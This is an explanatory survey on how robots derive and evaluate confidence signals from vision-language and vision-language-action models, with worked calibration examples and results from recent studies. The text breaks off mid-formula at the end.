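# Uncertainty in Vision-Language Models Used in Human-Robot Interaction: Evaluations and Their Findings

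## How robots use vision-language models around people, and what they can be uncertain about

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What is this person about to do?", it might answer "open the fridge". Robots that work near people need answers to such questions, including what someone is doing, which object an instruction refers to, and whether a situation is dangerous. Human-robot interaction is the research field that studies these robots. Much of it concerns shared workspaces, where a robot and a person work at the same time without a barrier between them.

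VLMs give wrong answers, and some questions can't yet be answered with certainty. A robot that acted on every answer would act on the mistakes too, but if it waited for certainty it would rarely act. Developers therefore give each answer a confidence signal, a number that should track how likely the answer is to be right. Research on how far robots can rely on these signals is recent. Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, as the first systematic evaluation of uncertainty in VLMs that recognise people's short-term actions for human-robot interaction.

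### From text answers to robot movements

Many current VLMs have three parts, according to *VISOR* (2026), a paper on using VLMs to judge robot tests. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers that represent its content. A small adapter converts those numbers into a form that a large language model can process. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models on very large collections of images paired with text, so a VLM can often name objects that no robotics team has shown a robot.

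A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so in principle every answer comes with a probability. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation on robots that follow open-ended requests, points out that this probability applies to the sequence of tokens and does not prove that the sequence preserves what the user meant. For example, a model can assign a high probability to "Close the fridge" even when that wrongly describes what the person in the picture is doing.

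A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model whose developers wrote robot movements as text tokens and trained a VLM on robot recordings and web data together. Most VLAs for handling objects now output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the robot executes before querying the model again. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on automated testing of VLAs, describes a single step in which the model receives camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and outputs a chunk of target positions and orientations for the gripper. The robot's control system then computes the joint movements needed to reach them.

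Developers arrange the two kinds of model in several ways. Some use one network from image to movement. Others train a slow VLM and a fast action module together, and the two communicate through a list of numbers no person can read. In a hierarchical design, the upper model produces something readable, such as the subtask "hold the door", and a separately trained model carries it out. Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows this design. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a VLM that talks with people and plans tasks lasting several minutes, and according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it hands execution to a lower-level VLA. Roboticists could connect an early model of the same line, Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in March 2025, to their robots' existing low-level controllers. Kadam and Parsa mention another variant from late 2026, in which the general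 models Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen control robot arms by writing and running control code, though Google has not published the method in detail.

The arrangement matters because an evaluator can mark a readable subtask right or wrong, and checking a confidence signal requires such marks. Movements are harder to mark because the arm can reach the same bottle by several different paths, as Quartey notes of learned control in general. If a VLA's outputs vary from one run to the next, it may simply have several good options. That variation differs from uncertainty about whether the person wants the bottle.

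### One case, from camera image to movement

Suppose a person reaches towards an open fridge while a robot with an arm stands beside them, ready to help. The robot sends the last few seconds of its camera video to a VLM and prompts it for the person's most likely next actions. The model returns a ranked list with confidences, such as "close fridge" at 0.50, "remove food" at 0.30 and "take bottle" at 0.10. The robot must decide what to do before the person's next action begins, so the model has only video of what came before, a condition known as partial observation.

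Ordinary software then compares the confidences with a threshold. Under this method, called confidence gating, the robot acts only when confidence passes the threshold, and otherwise waits, asks or falls back on a safe default. With a threshold of 0.39, "close fridge" passes and the robot may push the door. If two candidates had passed, the robot could have asked which one the person intended. If none had passed, it could have waited for another second of video and queried the model again. Once the robot commits to an action, the VLM's choice goes as a subtask to a VLA or a conventional controller, which turns it into joint movements.

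The three candidates and the threshold come from a real clip that Du and colleagues analysed, but the three confidences above are invented. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial VLM, on first-person kitchen video. The person in the clip went on to close the fridge. The researchers computed the model's confidences in four ways. One put all three candidates above the threshold, one put only "close fridge" above it, one put only the wrong answer "remove food" above it, and one put none above it. A gated robot would have behaved differently in each case. However, the study simulated the gating on recorded video without a robot, and the camera was on the person rather than on a machine facing them.

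Slow models limit what such a loop can do for safety. VLAs built on large models run at a few hertz (times per second), while a robot's motors take commands tens to hundreds of times per second. Kadam and Parsa collect the published figures. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots, runs its VLM at 10 hertz and outputs actions at 120. Gemini Robotics, with most of its network in a data centre, took about 250 milliseconds from observation to action. MemER, a hierarchical system with a memory, queries its upper model about once per second. A hand moving at one metre per second covers 25 centimetres in 250 milliseconds and a full metre in a second, so even a correct answer about the hand's position can be out of date by the time the arm moves.

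For this reason, conventional safety functions run beneath the learned components. These include emergency stops, limits on speed and force, and minimum distances, all of which robot safety standards cover. They follow fixed rules and don't depend on guessing what a person intends. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, shows how the layers could fit together in an imagined factory aisle where two mobile robots pass among workers. The system runs in a loop in which it observes, models the situation, estimates its uncertainty and then intervenes. Learned components decide when to explain a movement, ask a question or change the order in which the robots pass. The design uses a fixed rule to keep the robots away from people because an auditor can read such a rule.

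That rule still accounts for uncertainty, because the distance the robot keeps is the sum of a fixed margin, the error in tracking the person and the error in forecasting where the person will be. When the forecast is poor, the robot keeps a greater distance. An overconfident forecast would therefore shrink the distance, though the fixed margin would remain. The aisle is a worked example that nobody has built, and it locates people by radio badges, without cameras, so it doesn't show how well a VLM would forecast their movements.

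### Four sources of uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to robots in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to the robot's missing knowledge or insufficient ability, and aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the environment or the event itself. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty. In the fridge example, four things can go wrong, and not all of them fit neatly into one category.

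When a person reaches toward an open fridge, closing the door and taking a bottle may begin with the same movement, so for half a second the video doesn't show which one is coming. This uncertainty looks aleatoric because no amount of extra training would let a model tell the two actions apart from identical frames, but it also looks epistemic because another half second of video would resolve it. Sun and colleagues classify a similar case as epistemic, in which a robot told to fetch a toy car from under a table cannot see the car and the sensible next action is to move and look. For a designer, the label matters less than the remedy, which in both cases is to gather more evidence before acting. At the fridge the robot only has to wait for that evidence, but by then it may be too late to help.

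If the person says "Pass me the bottle" and there are two bottles on the shelf, only the speaker can settle which one is meant, by answering a question or by pointing. Waiting does not help, and neither does a better detector, which would find both bottles with great certainty. Quartey makes the same point about a request for a red book in a room with several, where a system can recognise the category correctly and still pick the wrong book.

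The third source of uncertainty is something the model has not learned to handle. For example, the fridge may have a type of childproof latch that was absent from the training images, or the "bottle" may be a laboratory container that must stay upright. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more frames of the same latch will not reduce it, but better training data or a person who takes over might. It is also hard to detect with a confidence signal, because the score does not necessarily drop when the image contains something unfamiliar.

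Finally, the robot can be uncertain because the scene changes. Some of this uncertainty is aleatoric, since a second person may walk up while the arm is moving, and no model can forecast that from the frames it has. Another part is epistemic and arises when the robot's record of the scene goes out of date. Quartey treats whether that record still matches reality as a separate question from whether the robot understood the request and whether its action worked. The robot often causes the mismatch itself. After it takes a bottle from the shelf, a map that still shows the bottle there is wrong, and the next instruction may depend on that map.

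Sun and colleagues found that researchers describe unclear instructions inconsistently, using "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably or calling any lack of information an ambiguity. They propose separating three terms. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge. Ambiguity arises when an expression has two or more distinct interpretations, as with "the apple" when several lie on the table. Vagueness arises when a concept has no sharp boundary, as with "thoroughly" in "Clean this table thoroughly". For a robot at a fridge, "the bottle" is ambiguous if there are several, and "leave the door open a little" is vague. The distinction is useful in practice because "Which bottle?" has a short list of possible answers, unlike "How far is a little?"

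The proposal is conceptual, based on dictionary definitions and example instructions rather than an experiment, and its categories overlap. Sun and colleagues equate vagueness that comes from a robot's limited knowledge with epistemic uncertainty, and they classify speech garbled by passing noise as both ambiguity and aleatoric uncertainty. The proposal works better as a checklist for designers than as a set of mutually exclusive categories.

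Moghaddam and Alipour instead identify four recurring sources of uncertainty: the model's own predictions, the human's state and competence, the meaning of what people say, and a changed environment. The fridge list omits the human's state, which can matter. In their aisle example, a worker who no longer glances up at an approaching robot may be used to it or may have become complacent, and the two look the same until the robot does something unusual. Only 10 of the 50 works they reviewed model uncertainty about the human, and Moghaddam and Alipour judge the methods for the model's own predictions to be far more developed than the rest.

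A single confidence number combines all these kinds of uncertainty. If the VLM gives its best guess a confidence of 0.30, the gate stops the robot from acting, which may well be right. But the robot cannot determine from this number whether to wait for more video, ask which bottle the person means, call for help or look again. The wrong choice wastes the person's time without reducing the uncertainty.

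### What makes a confidence signal good

To define the usual measures, suppose the model made ten predictions about people at fridges. It gave five of them a confidence of 0.9, and three of those were right. It gave the other five a confidence of 0.5, and one of those was right.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

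Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 would be right. Here only six in ten are right, so the model is overconfident. It is equally overconfident at confidence 0.5.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one figure. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

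ECE = (5/10) × |0.9 − 0.6| + (5/10) × |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.30

Zero is the best possible score. The score depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. Du and colleagues use ten groups of equal width between 0 and 1.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The example has four right answers and six wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

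So a confidence signal that is off by 30 percentage points still separates right predictions from wrong ones better than chance, and a gate can use it. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot acts on the five predictions with confidence 0.9 and holds back on the rest. Execution coverage, the share of cases in which a gated robot acts, is 50%. Selective accuracy, the share of those actions that are right, is 60%, compared with 40% if the robot had acted on all ten predictions. The gate prevented four wrong actions and one right one. Two of the five remaining actions are still wrong, whereas a confidence of 0.9, taken at face value, implies about one error in ten.

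Confidences can have either property without the other. If every 0.9 became 0.6 and every 0.5 became 0.2, the ECE would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.71 because the order of the answers would not change. The robot would also make the same decisions if someone lowered the threshold to match. If all ten confidences were 0.4 instead, the ECE would again be zero, since four of the ten answers are right, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5. The gate would then be useless, because the robot would act either every time or never, depending on the threshold.

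This is why Du and colleagues evaluate calibration and gating separately. They expect that raising the threshold on a useful signal will steadily lower coverage and raise selective accuracy. Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold in advance. A designer who wants at most one wrong action in ten can set the threshold at 0.9 if the signal is calibrated. If it isn't, the designer needs test data from the kitchen in question to find out how accurate the robot is at that threshold. A small test isn't enough, because with five executed actions, one extra mistake changes selective accuracy by 20 percentage points.

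### Hazard and disruption

All of these measures count errors, but errors at a fridge differ in their consequences. Du and colleagues warn that overconfident early predictions can lead to "unsafe or disruptive interaction". A hazard is a potential source of physical harm to a person, whereas a disruption is a setback to the work that injures nobody, such as a needless stop or question, or a wrong action that someone has to undo.

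Suppose the model predicts "close fridge" with high confidence and the robot pushes the door, but the person is reaching for a bottle. The moving door is a hazard because it can trap the person's hand against the frame. Whether it injures anyone depends on how hard the robot pushes, how soon it detects resistance, and whether its lower-level safety functions stop its arm.

The opposite mistake has a milder result. If the model predicts "remove food" and the robot brings a tray, but the person closes the fridge, the disruption is that somebody has to put the tray away. The error in the recorded clip was of this kind, and one way of computing confidence left only "remove food" above the threshold. Either mistake would count as one wrong prediction in ECE, AUROC and selective accuracy.

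## Where a model's stated confidence comes from

Developers have to derive a confidence for a VLM's answer because the model doesn't supply a single official one. They can read the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens, prompt it to state a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Du and colleagues refined repeated questioning by merging several ranked lists of predicted kitchen actions into one. These methods can give very different confidences for the same answer, and they differ in how much time and access to the model they need.

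### Token probabilities

A developer who can read the probabilities of an answer's tokens can compute a confidence score by multiplying them, which gives the probability of the whole answer, or by averaging them. Suppose the model answers "close fridge" with 0.60 for "close" and 0.95 for "fridge". The product is 0.57 and the average is about 0.78, so a robot with a threshold of 0.7 would wait if it used the product and act if it used the average. The product also shrinks as answers get longer, even when every token is nearly certain.

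A model can also seem less confident than it is when it splits its probability among different wordings of the same action. If it gives "close fridge" 0.30, "shut the fridge door" 0.25 and "close refrigerator" 0.15, no single answer looks likely, although together they total 0.70. Developers can avoid this by listing the possible answers under letters and reading the probability of each letter, provided they know the possible answers in advance.

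Reading token probabilities takes almost no extra time because the model computes them anyway. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read them, but most commercial services hide them. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested 18 VLMs in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, and only two of the commercial ones, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, provided token probabilities. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, could not get them from Google's models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. A robotics company that rents a model with hidden token probabilities has to use one of the other methods.

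Azad and colleagues recorded the probabilities that 16 of the 18 models gave to the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. The questions came from six datasets covering school science, university subjects, mathematics and medicine. The researchers turned the probabilities into prediction sets, which are lists of the answers a model keeps open. They used half of each dataset to set a cut-off at which the list should contain the right answer 90% of the time, and measured the length of the lists on the other half. InternVL3 8B had the shortest and therefore most useful lists, with 3.7 options on average, and LLaVA 1.5 7B had the longest, with 4.9. Within the same family, larger models mostly had shorter lists. The researchers conclude that models with more knowledge also estimate its limits better.

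The evidence supports this only in part, because the length of the lists depends heavily on accuracy. InternVL3 8B correctly answered 90.4% of the questions in ScienceQA, the school science set, so its first choice alone meets a 90% target, whatever its confidences are.

Some models' raw probabilities look much worse than their prediction sets. Azad and colleagues also report entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option and grows as the probability spreads out. For Gemma 3 27B on mathematics problems in pictures, the average entropy was 0.137, which implies that the model gave its first choice a probability of at least 0.90 on average. Yet it got only 33.3% of the answers right. Its low entropy therefore indicates severe overconfidence, although the researchers count low entropy as a good sign. The prediction sets kept an average of 4.6 of at most six options,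 because they were calibrated on half of the data, where the first choice was often wrong.

### A number the model states

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a number. This works with any model that answers in text, and it adds only a few tokens to the answer. However, the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may not match the model's internal probabilities.

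Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked three commercial VLMs, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100%. They showed the models pictures with increasing amounts of noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. Accuracy fell as the pictures got worse, but stated confidence did not fall at the same pace and often stayed between 80 and 100%. Asked what a sheep had on it, GPT-4 Vision correctly named its ear tag with 95% confidence. After the researchers added some noise to the picture, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

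In the counting tasks, the models were prompted to give a range that would contain the true number 95% of the time. For most combinations of model and picture quality, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained it. The models often had a reasonable estimate but put far too narrow a range around it. All three models are several generations old, and the test used only 78 different questions, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

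Small models, which can run on a robot's own computer, seem to have the same problem. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with average token probability on the same answers. Qwen2-VL-2B had to identify the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options each time. Ferdous tested it on the original photographs and on versions with six kinds of degradation, each at three strengths. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows how well stated confidence and token probability each separated right answers from wrong ones in five of these conditions.

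| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate darkness | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Except in severe darkness, token probability did much better. Some of these figures rest on very few errors. An accuracy of 0.99 on 100 photographs means one wrong answer, so the 0.92 in the first row describes where that one mistake ranked among the right answers. The rows for glare, blur and moderate darkness are better evidence because they have 7 to 13 mistakes each. Ferdous used one prompt per model, and another wording might have produced more varied numbers. The second model in the study, SmolVLM, rarely stated any number. Even with the best of three prompts, it did so in one of five trial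 runs.

A prompt can also ask for a separate likelihood for each option. Azad and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which do not expose their token probabilities, and checked the method on GPT-4o mini, which does. The correlation between stated and token-based confidence ranged from 0.04 to 0.47 over five datasets and averaged 0.29. The researchers call this moderate to strong, which overstates it. Their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 give the same list lengths on all six datasets, although the datasets differ in their number of options. This looks like a mistake in the table, so the figures for that model should carry little weight.

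### Agreement between repeated answers

A VLM can pick each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. The same question can then get different answers on different runs, and the share of runs that agree can serve as a confidence signal. This needs no special access to the model, but it takes time. If one answer takes 250 milliseconds, ten in a row take 2.5 seconds, and a person standing at an open fridge may have closed the door by then. A robot with enough hardware can reduce the delay by computing the answers in parallel.

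Confidence estimated from a small number of samples is coarse. With five samples, the most common answer can only have a share of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so thresholds of 0.21 and 0.39 lead to the same behaviour. The estimate is also noisy. If a model gives a particular answer half the time on average, at least four of five samples will contain it in about 19% of cases by chance.

Software also has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a widely used measure, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If ten answers all mean "close the fridge", the entropy is zero. If seven mean that and three mean "take out food", it is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61.

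A more serious weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2025) reports this for 5,000 pictures of galaxies that volunteers had sorted by shape. Where the volunteers disagreed about a galaxy, the VLMs were less accurate, but their repeated answers agreed with each other just as much as on the clear cases, and their descriptions of the pictures were no more varied. The researchers suspect that the models had too little knowledge of galaxies to detect the ambiguity. On corrupted pictures of everyday things, the descriptions did become more varied as the corruption increased. Agreement between answers is therefore least trustworthy where the robot's model lacks specialist knowledge, for instance with unusual laboratory equipment.

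VLM-UQBench can help show whether the extra answers are worth the time. Wang and colleagues sorted 572 items from VizWiz by their source of uncertainty. Each item is a photograph and a question from a blind person who wanted to know what was in front of them. In 150 items, the picture is the problem, for example because it is blurred, dark or partly covered. In another 150, the question is vague or makes no sense. In 122, the picture and the question are each fine but don't fit together. The remaining 150 are clean. The researchers then tested whether uncertainty scores were higher on the problematic items than on the clean ones. Their AUROC measures how well the scores separate these two groups, not whether the answers are right.

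On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy computed from ten answers had an AUROC of 0.85 for picture problems, 0.89 for question problems and 0.80 for mismatches. The token probability of one ordinary answer had AUROCs of 0.84, 0.88 and 0.82. The margin of error is 0.04 to 0.07, so the ten extra answers gave no measurable improvement on this model. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, where token probabilities are unavailable, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.75.

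### Poor pictures, unfamiliar objects and ambiguous requests

A robot may have to interpret images that are blurred by motion, partly blocked or dark. Ferdous's results suggest that motion blur is manageable, since Qwen2-VL-2B stayed accurate and its token probabilities still flagged most of its errors. But when he cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, the model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 that guessing would give, while its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average token probability by only 0.06. SmolVLM failed in the same way, with an accuracy of 0.42, and its token probabilities were hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

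Recalibration didn't help with degraded photographs. Ferdous fitted a correction to one confidence signal on clean photographs, where it nearly removed the calibration error, then applied it unchanged to the degraded ones. In severe darkness, it raised the ECE from 0.65 to 0.76. He recommends checking a picture's brightness before passing it to the model. This is easy and sensible for a robot, though he used photographs of food and darkened them with software.

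VLM-UQBench tests a wider range of picture problems, including covered areas. In one part, Wang and colleagues degraded clean pictures. In 117 of 168 settings, the uncertainty scores rose by more than the random variation between samples. Another part used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. There, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused Qwen2.5-VL-7B to get 40.9% of the questions about object properties wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Across models and kinds of degradation, the uncertainty scores identified such new errors with a median AUROC of 0.69. That is better than chance, but a robot would still act on many errors.

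Some of the apparent success with bad pictures comes from refusals. Gemma 4 12B declined to answer 71% of the items with picture problems and 3% of the clean ones. Because refusals are longer than other answers, answer length alone detected these items with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Once Wang and colleagues corrected for length, the best score based on repeated answers reached only 0.67. A refusal gives a robot useful information without extra work. But prompts that demanded a short answer reduced refusals on four models, from 27–71% to 11–43%. Robot software usually needs short answers in a fixed format, so it may suppress refusals too.

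A prompt can also encourage a model to refuse to answer. The choice between answering and refusing works like a stated confidence with just two levels. Wang and Nalisnick asked VLMs to sort pictures into ten everyday categories, such as cats and cars. Smaller and older models mistook a very noisy picture of a cat for a dog, a person or a car. When the prompt allowed the answer "unknown" for unclear pictures, these models used it, and their remaining answers were right much more often.

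The same instruction helped with unfamiliar objects. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,800 pictures that belonged to the categories with 1,200 that didn't. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 98.6% of the pictures that didn't belong, and Llama 3.2 11B rejected 71.8%. Nearly all the rejections were justified. So a robot that has to choose from a list of known objects or actions should always have "none of these" as an option.

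Giving a model the option to refuse can make it useless on specialist material. One test mixed 1,000 heart traces with 500 pictures of random lines. GPT-4o mini rejected all the random lines, but only 36% of its rejections were justified, so it must have also rejected almost 900 of the real traces. A robot that did this would constantly stop and ask questions. Llama 3.2 11B made the opposite mistake and accepted most of the random lines.

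Ambiguous requests are harder to detect than bad pictures. Of the 122 items in VLM-UQBench where the picture and question don't fit together, 113 contain an ambiguous reference, such as a request for "the bottle" when there are two. Semantic entropy and similar scores detected this group worst on eight of the nine VLMs. The scores do respond to obvious ambiguity. When Wang and colleagues edited questions about the computer-generated scenes so that several objects fitted the description, uncertainty rose clearly more often than after a harmless edit on both models they tested. The benchmark doesn't test whether a score can distinguish an ambiguous request from a blurred picture, which a robot would need to do to choose between asking for clarification and looking again.

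### Confidence in a movement

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) treats confidence as an estimate of the probability that the whole task will succeed, because VLAs output movements, which are hard to mark right or wrong. A model is calibrated when the share of its attempts that succeed matches its confidence.

Two of the three methods transfer badly to these models. Current VLAs can't reliably answer questions about their own confidence. A robot also can't carry out the same movement ten times in the real world to see how often it works, least of all if the first attempt breaks a glass. Zollo and Zemel therefore use token probabilities, which limits their study to VLAs that write movements as tokens. OpenVLA, for example, describes a movement in seven dimensions: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. In each, it chooses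 the likeliest from a fixed set of values. If p₁ to p₇ are the probabilities of the chosen values, the confidence is

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) / 7

An average like this can hide a low probability in one dimension. If six dimensions have a probability of 0.9 and the gripper has 0.3, c is still 0.81, even though the robot may be about to drop the cup.

An operator also wants to know how likely the robot is to succeed, but this number comes from a VLA trained to predict the next movement in recorded demonstrations, not success. Zollo and Zemel expect confidence and success to go together, because a VLA in a familiar situation will tend both to favour one movement strongly and to succeed. They tested this hypothesis in LIBERO, a simulation in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They ran four VLAs, one of them also in two compressed versions, on up to four groups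 of tasks, for a total of 22 combinations with 500 attempts each. For every attempt they recorded the confidence before the first movement and whether the task succeeded, and computed the ECE from the two.

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error tended to be lower where the robot succeeded more often. Part of this is trivial, since a VLA that nearly always succeeds will have low calibration error if its confidence is always high. Zollo and Zemel checked this by giving every attempt in a group the same average confidence, and found that this effect explained only part of the pattern. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend. Both encode movements in a compressed form in which a token doesn't correspond to a single dimension, which may make token probability less closely related to success.

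The reliability of confidence also changes during a task. With OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse again. Confidence differed most between successful and failed attempts around the middle. Near the end, a VLA that has already knocked the object over can still have high confidence in its next movement, although the task can no longer succeed. For a robot beside a person, the decision whether to start moving therefore comes when confidence is least reliable. The robot also can't identify the halfway point during an attempt, because the researchers calculated progress from the attempt's total length, which is known only after it ends.

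Zollo and Zemel illustrate a possible use with a task in which the robot puts a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot when its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that point in the task and the gripper is close to an object. In one attempt, confidence dropped between 20% and 40% of the way through the attempt, before the robot reached the bottle and knocked it over, so the rule could have prevented the accident. In another, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The rule would also have interrupted some successful attempts. These are only examples, and Zollo and Zemel did not measure how often the rule would help.

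Two corrections reduced the calibration error in most cases. In the first, another language model rephrased each instruction in 20 ways, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and the researchers averaged the resulting confidences. This cut OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40%. It requires 20 additional predictions, though a robot with suitable hardware can compute them in parallel. The second correction addresses the gripper problem. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, so the researchers used attempts with known outcomes to fit a separate correction for each. This lowered the ECE by up to almost 20% and took hardly any extra time. Both results come from VLAs trained on these kinds of tasks, so errors could still be much larger in unfamiliar kitchens.

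### Clumsy successes and flow-based models

The work described so far counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, point out that robots often succeed clumsily. They may drop the object or bump into others and still reach the right result. The researchers ran OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0 in SimplerEnv, another simulation, on four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, stacking it and putting it inside something. Each model attempted each task in 500 scenes, for a total of 6,000 runs. Two engineers watched videos of 908 successful runs and rated their quality as high, medium or low, and a third settled disagreements. In the task of moving an object near another, a run could include one collision with a neighbouring object and still be rated medium.

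The study compared these ratings with eight measures of uncertainty. Four use token probabilities, such as the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely values. Three measure how abruptly the commands change from one step to the next, on the theory that an uncertain VLA wavers between movements. The eighth, execution variability, has the VLA propose a movement several times from the same camera image and measures how much the proposals differ. The robot carries out only one proposal, which avoids the problem of repeating real movements. Generating the proposals still takes computing power, and the researchers' hardware limited them to four.

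Five further measures describe the quality of the movement. Four measure how smoothly the gripper moves, and the fifth measures whether it keeps getting closer to its target. Several of the uncertainty and quality measures correlated moderately to strongly with the engineers' ratings, and some also helped distinguish successes from failures. π0 stood out because its executions were poor but its confidence was generally high. But a correlation doesn't make a measure calibrated. A jerkiness score has no natural scale from 0 to 1, so a developer would first have to find out which values correspond to which level of risk on their robot.

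π0 also shows why newer VLAs are difficult to assess. It uses flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a smooth movement. The final movement has no tokens and therefore no token probabilities. Valle and colleagues worked around this by taking probabilities from an earlier stage of the model, before the refinement. Errors that arise during the refinement may not show up in such a number, which could be one reason why π0 looked more confident than its movements deserved. Zollo and Zemel say that their way of measuring calibration would work for flow-based models too, if someone found a suitable confidence signal, but they have not validated one.

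Execution variability applies directly to flow-based models because different random numbers lead to different proposals. Valle and colleagues take large differences as a sign that the VLA is unsure. But the proposals may also differ because several paths are equally good, and the measured uncertainty would then be high even for a task the robot can do well.

None of these tests had a person in the workspace. The VLM benchmarks used still pictures, and both VLA studies used simulated arms working alone among objects and defined success accordingly. A robot that nudges a neighbouring can on its way to the target still completes its task, so a perfectly calibrated VLA would rightly report high confidence beforehand. That confidence would be just as well calibrated if the robot hit a person's hand instead of the can.

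## Confidence when predicting what a person will do next

A robot beside a person needs to predict what that person will do next, as well as have confidence in its own movements. Du and colleagues tested how far the confidence attached to such predictions can be trusted. Their claim to be the first to do so holds for predictions that a VLM makes before an action begins and that a robot would act on. But a year earlier, Bary, Fuchs and Macq (2025) studied the uncertainty of VLMs that recognise human actions, using sets of possible answers with guaranteed coverage.

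### Five lists of ten guesses

The clips come from two collections of first-person kitchen video: EGTEA Gaze+, with about 10,000 labelled actions, and EPIC-KITCHENS-100, with more than 90,000. Annotators labelled every action with a verb and a noun, such as "close fridge". Each clip ends before the labelled action starts, so the model has to predict the action without seeing it. In the standard task on EPIC-KITCHENS-100, the clip ends one second before the action. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper on models trained on video, also uses this task.

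Du and colleagues queried Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite five times per clip, using the same prompt and a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At 0 the five answers would have been nearly identical, while 0.8 allows some variation without producing nonsense. Each query returned ten guesses in order of likelihood. The researchers merged the five lists into one list of ten, with a confidence for each entry, and compared the result with a list from a single query.

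### Three ways of merging the lists

An invented example with three guesses per list shows how the methods differ. Three of the five runs return "close fridge" (stated confidence 0.5), "remove food" (0.3) and "take bottle" (0.2), in that order. The other two return "remove food" (0.8), "close fridge" (0.1) and "take bottle" (0.1).

The first method takes a majority vote at each rank. "Close fridge" comes first in three of five runs, so it wins the first rank with a confidence of 0.60. The second method does the same but weights each vote by its stated confidence. At the first rank, "close fridge" scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and "remove food" scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so "remove food" wins with a confidence of 1.6 / 3.1, or about 0.52.

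The third method, pairwise ranking, looks at whole lists. Whenever a list places one action above another, that counts as a win for the higher one. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning match results into ratings, then gives each action a score s such that the chance of action a beating action b is

P(a beats b) = e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b))

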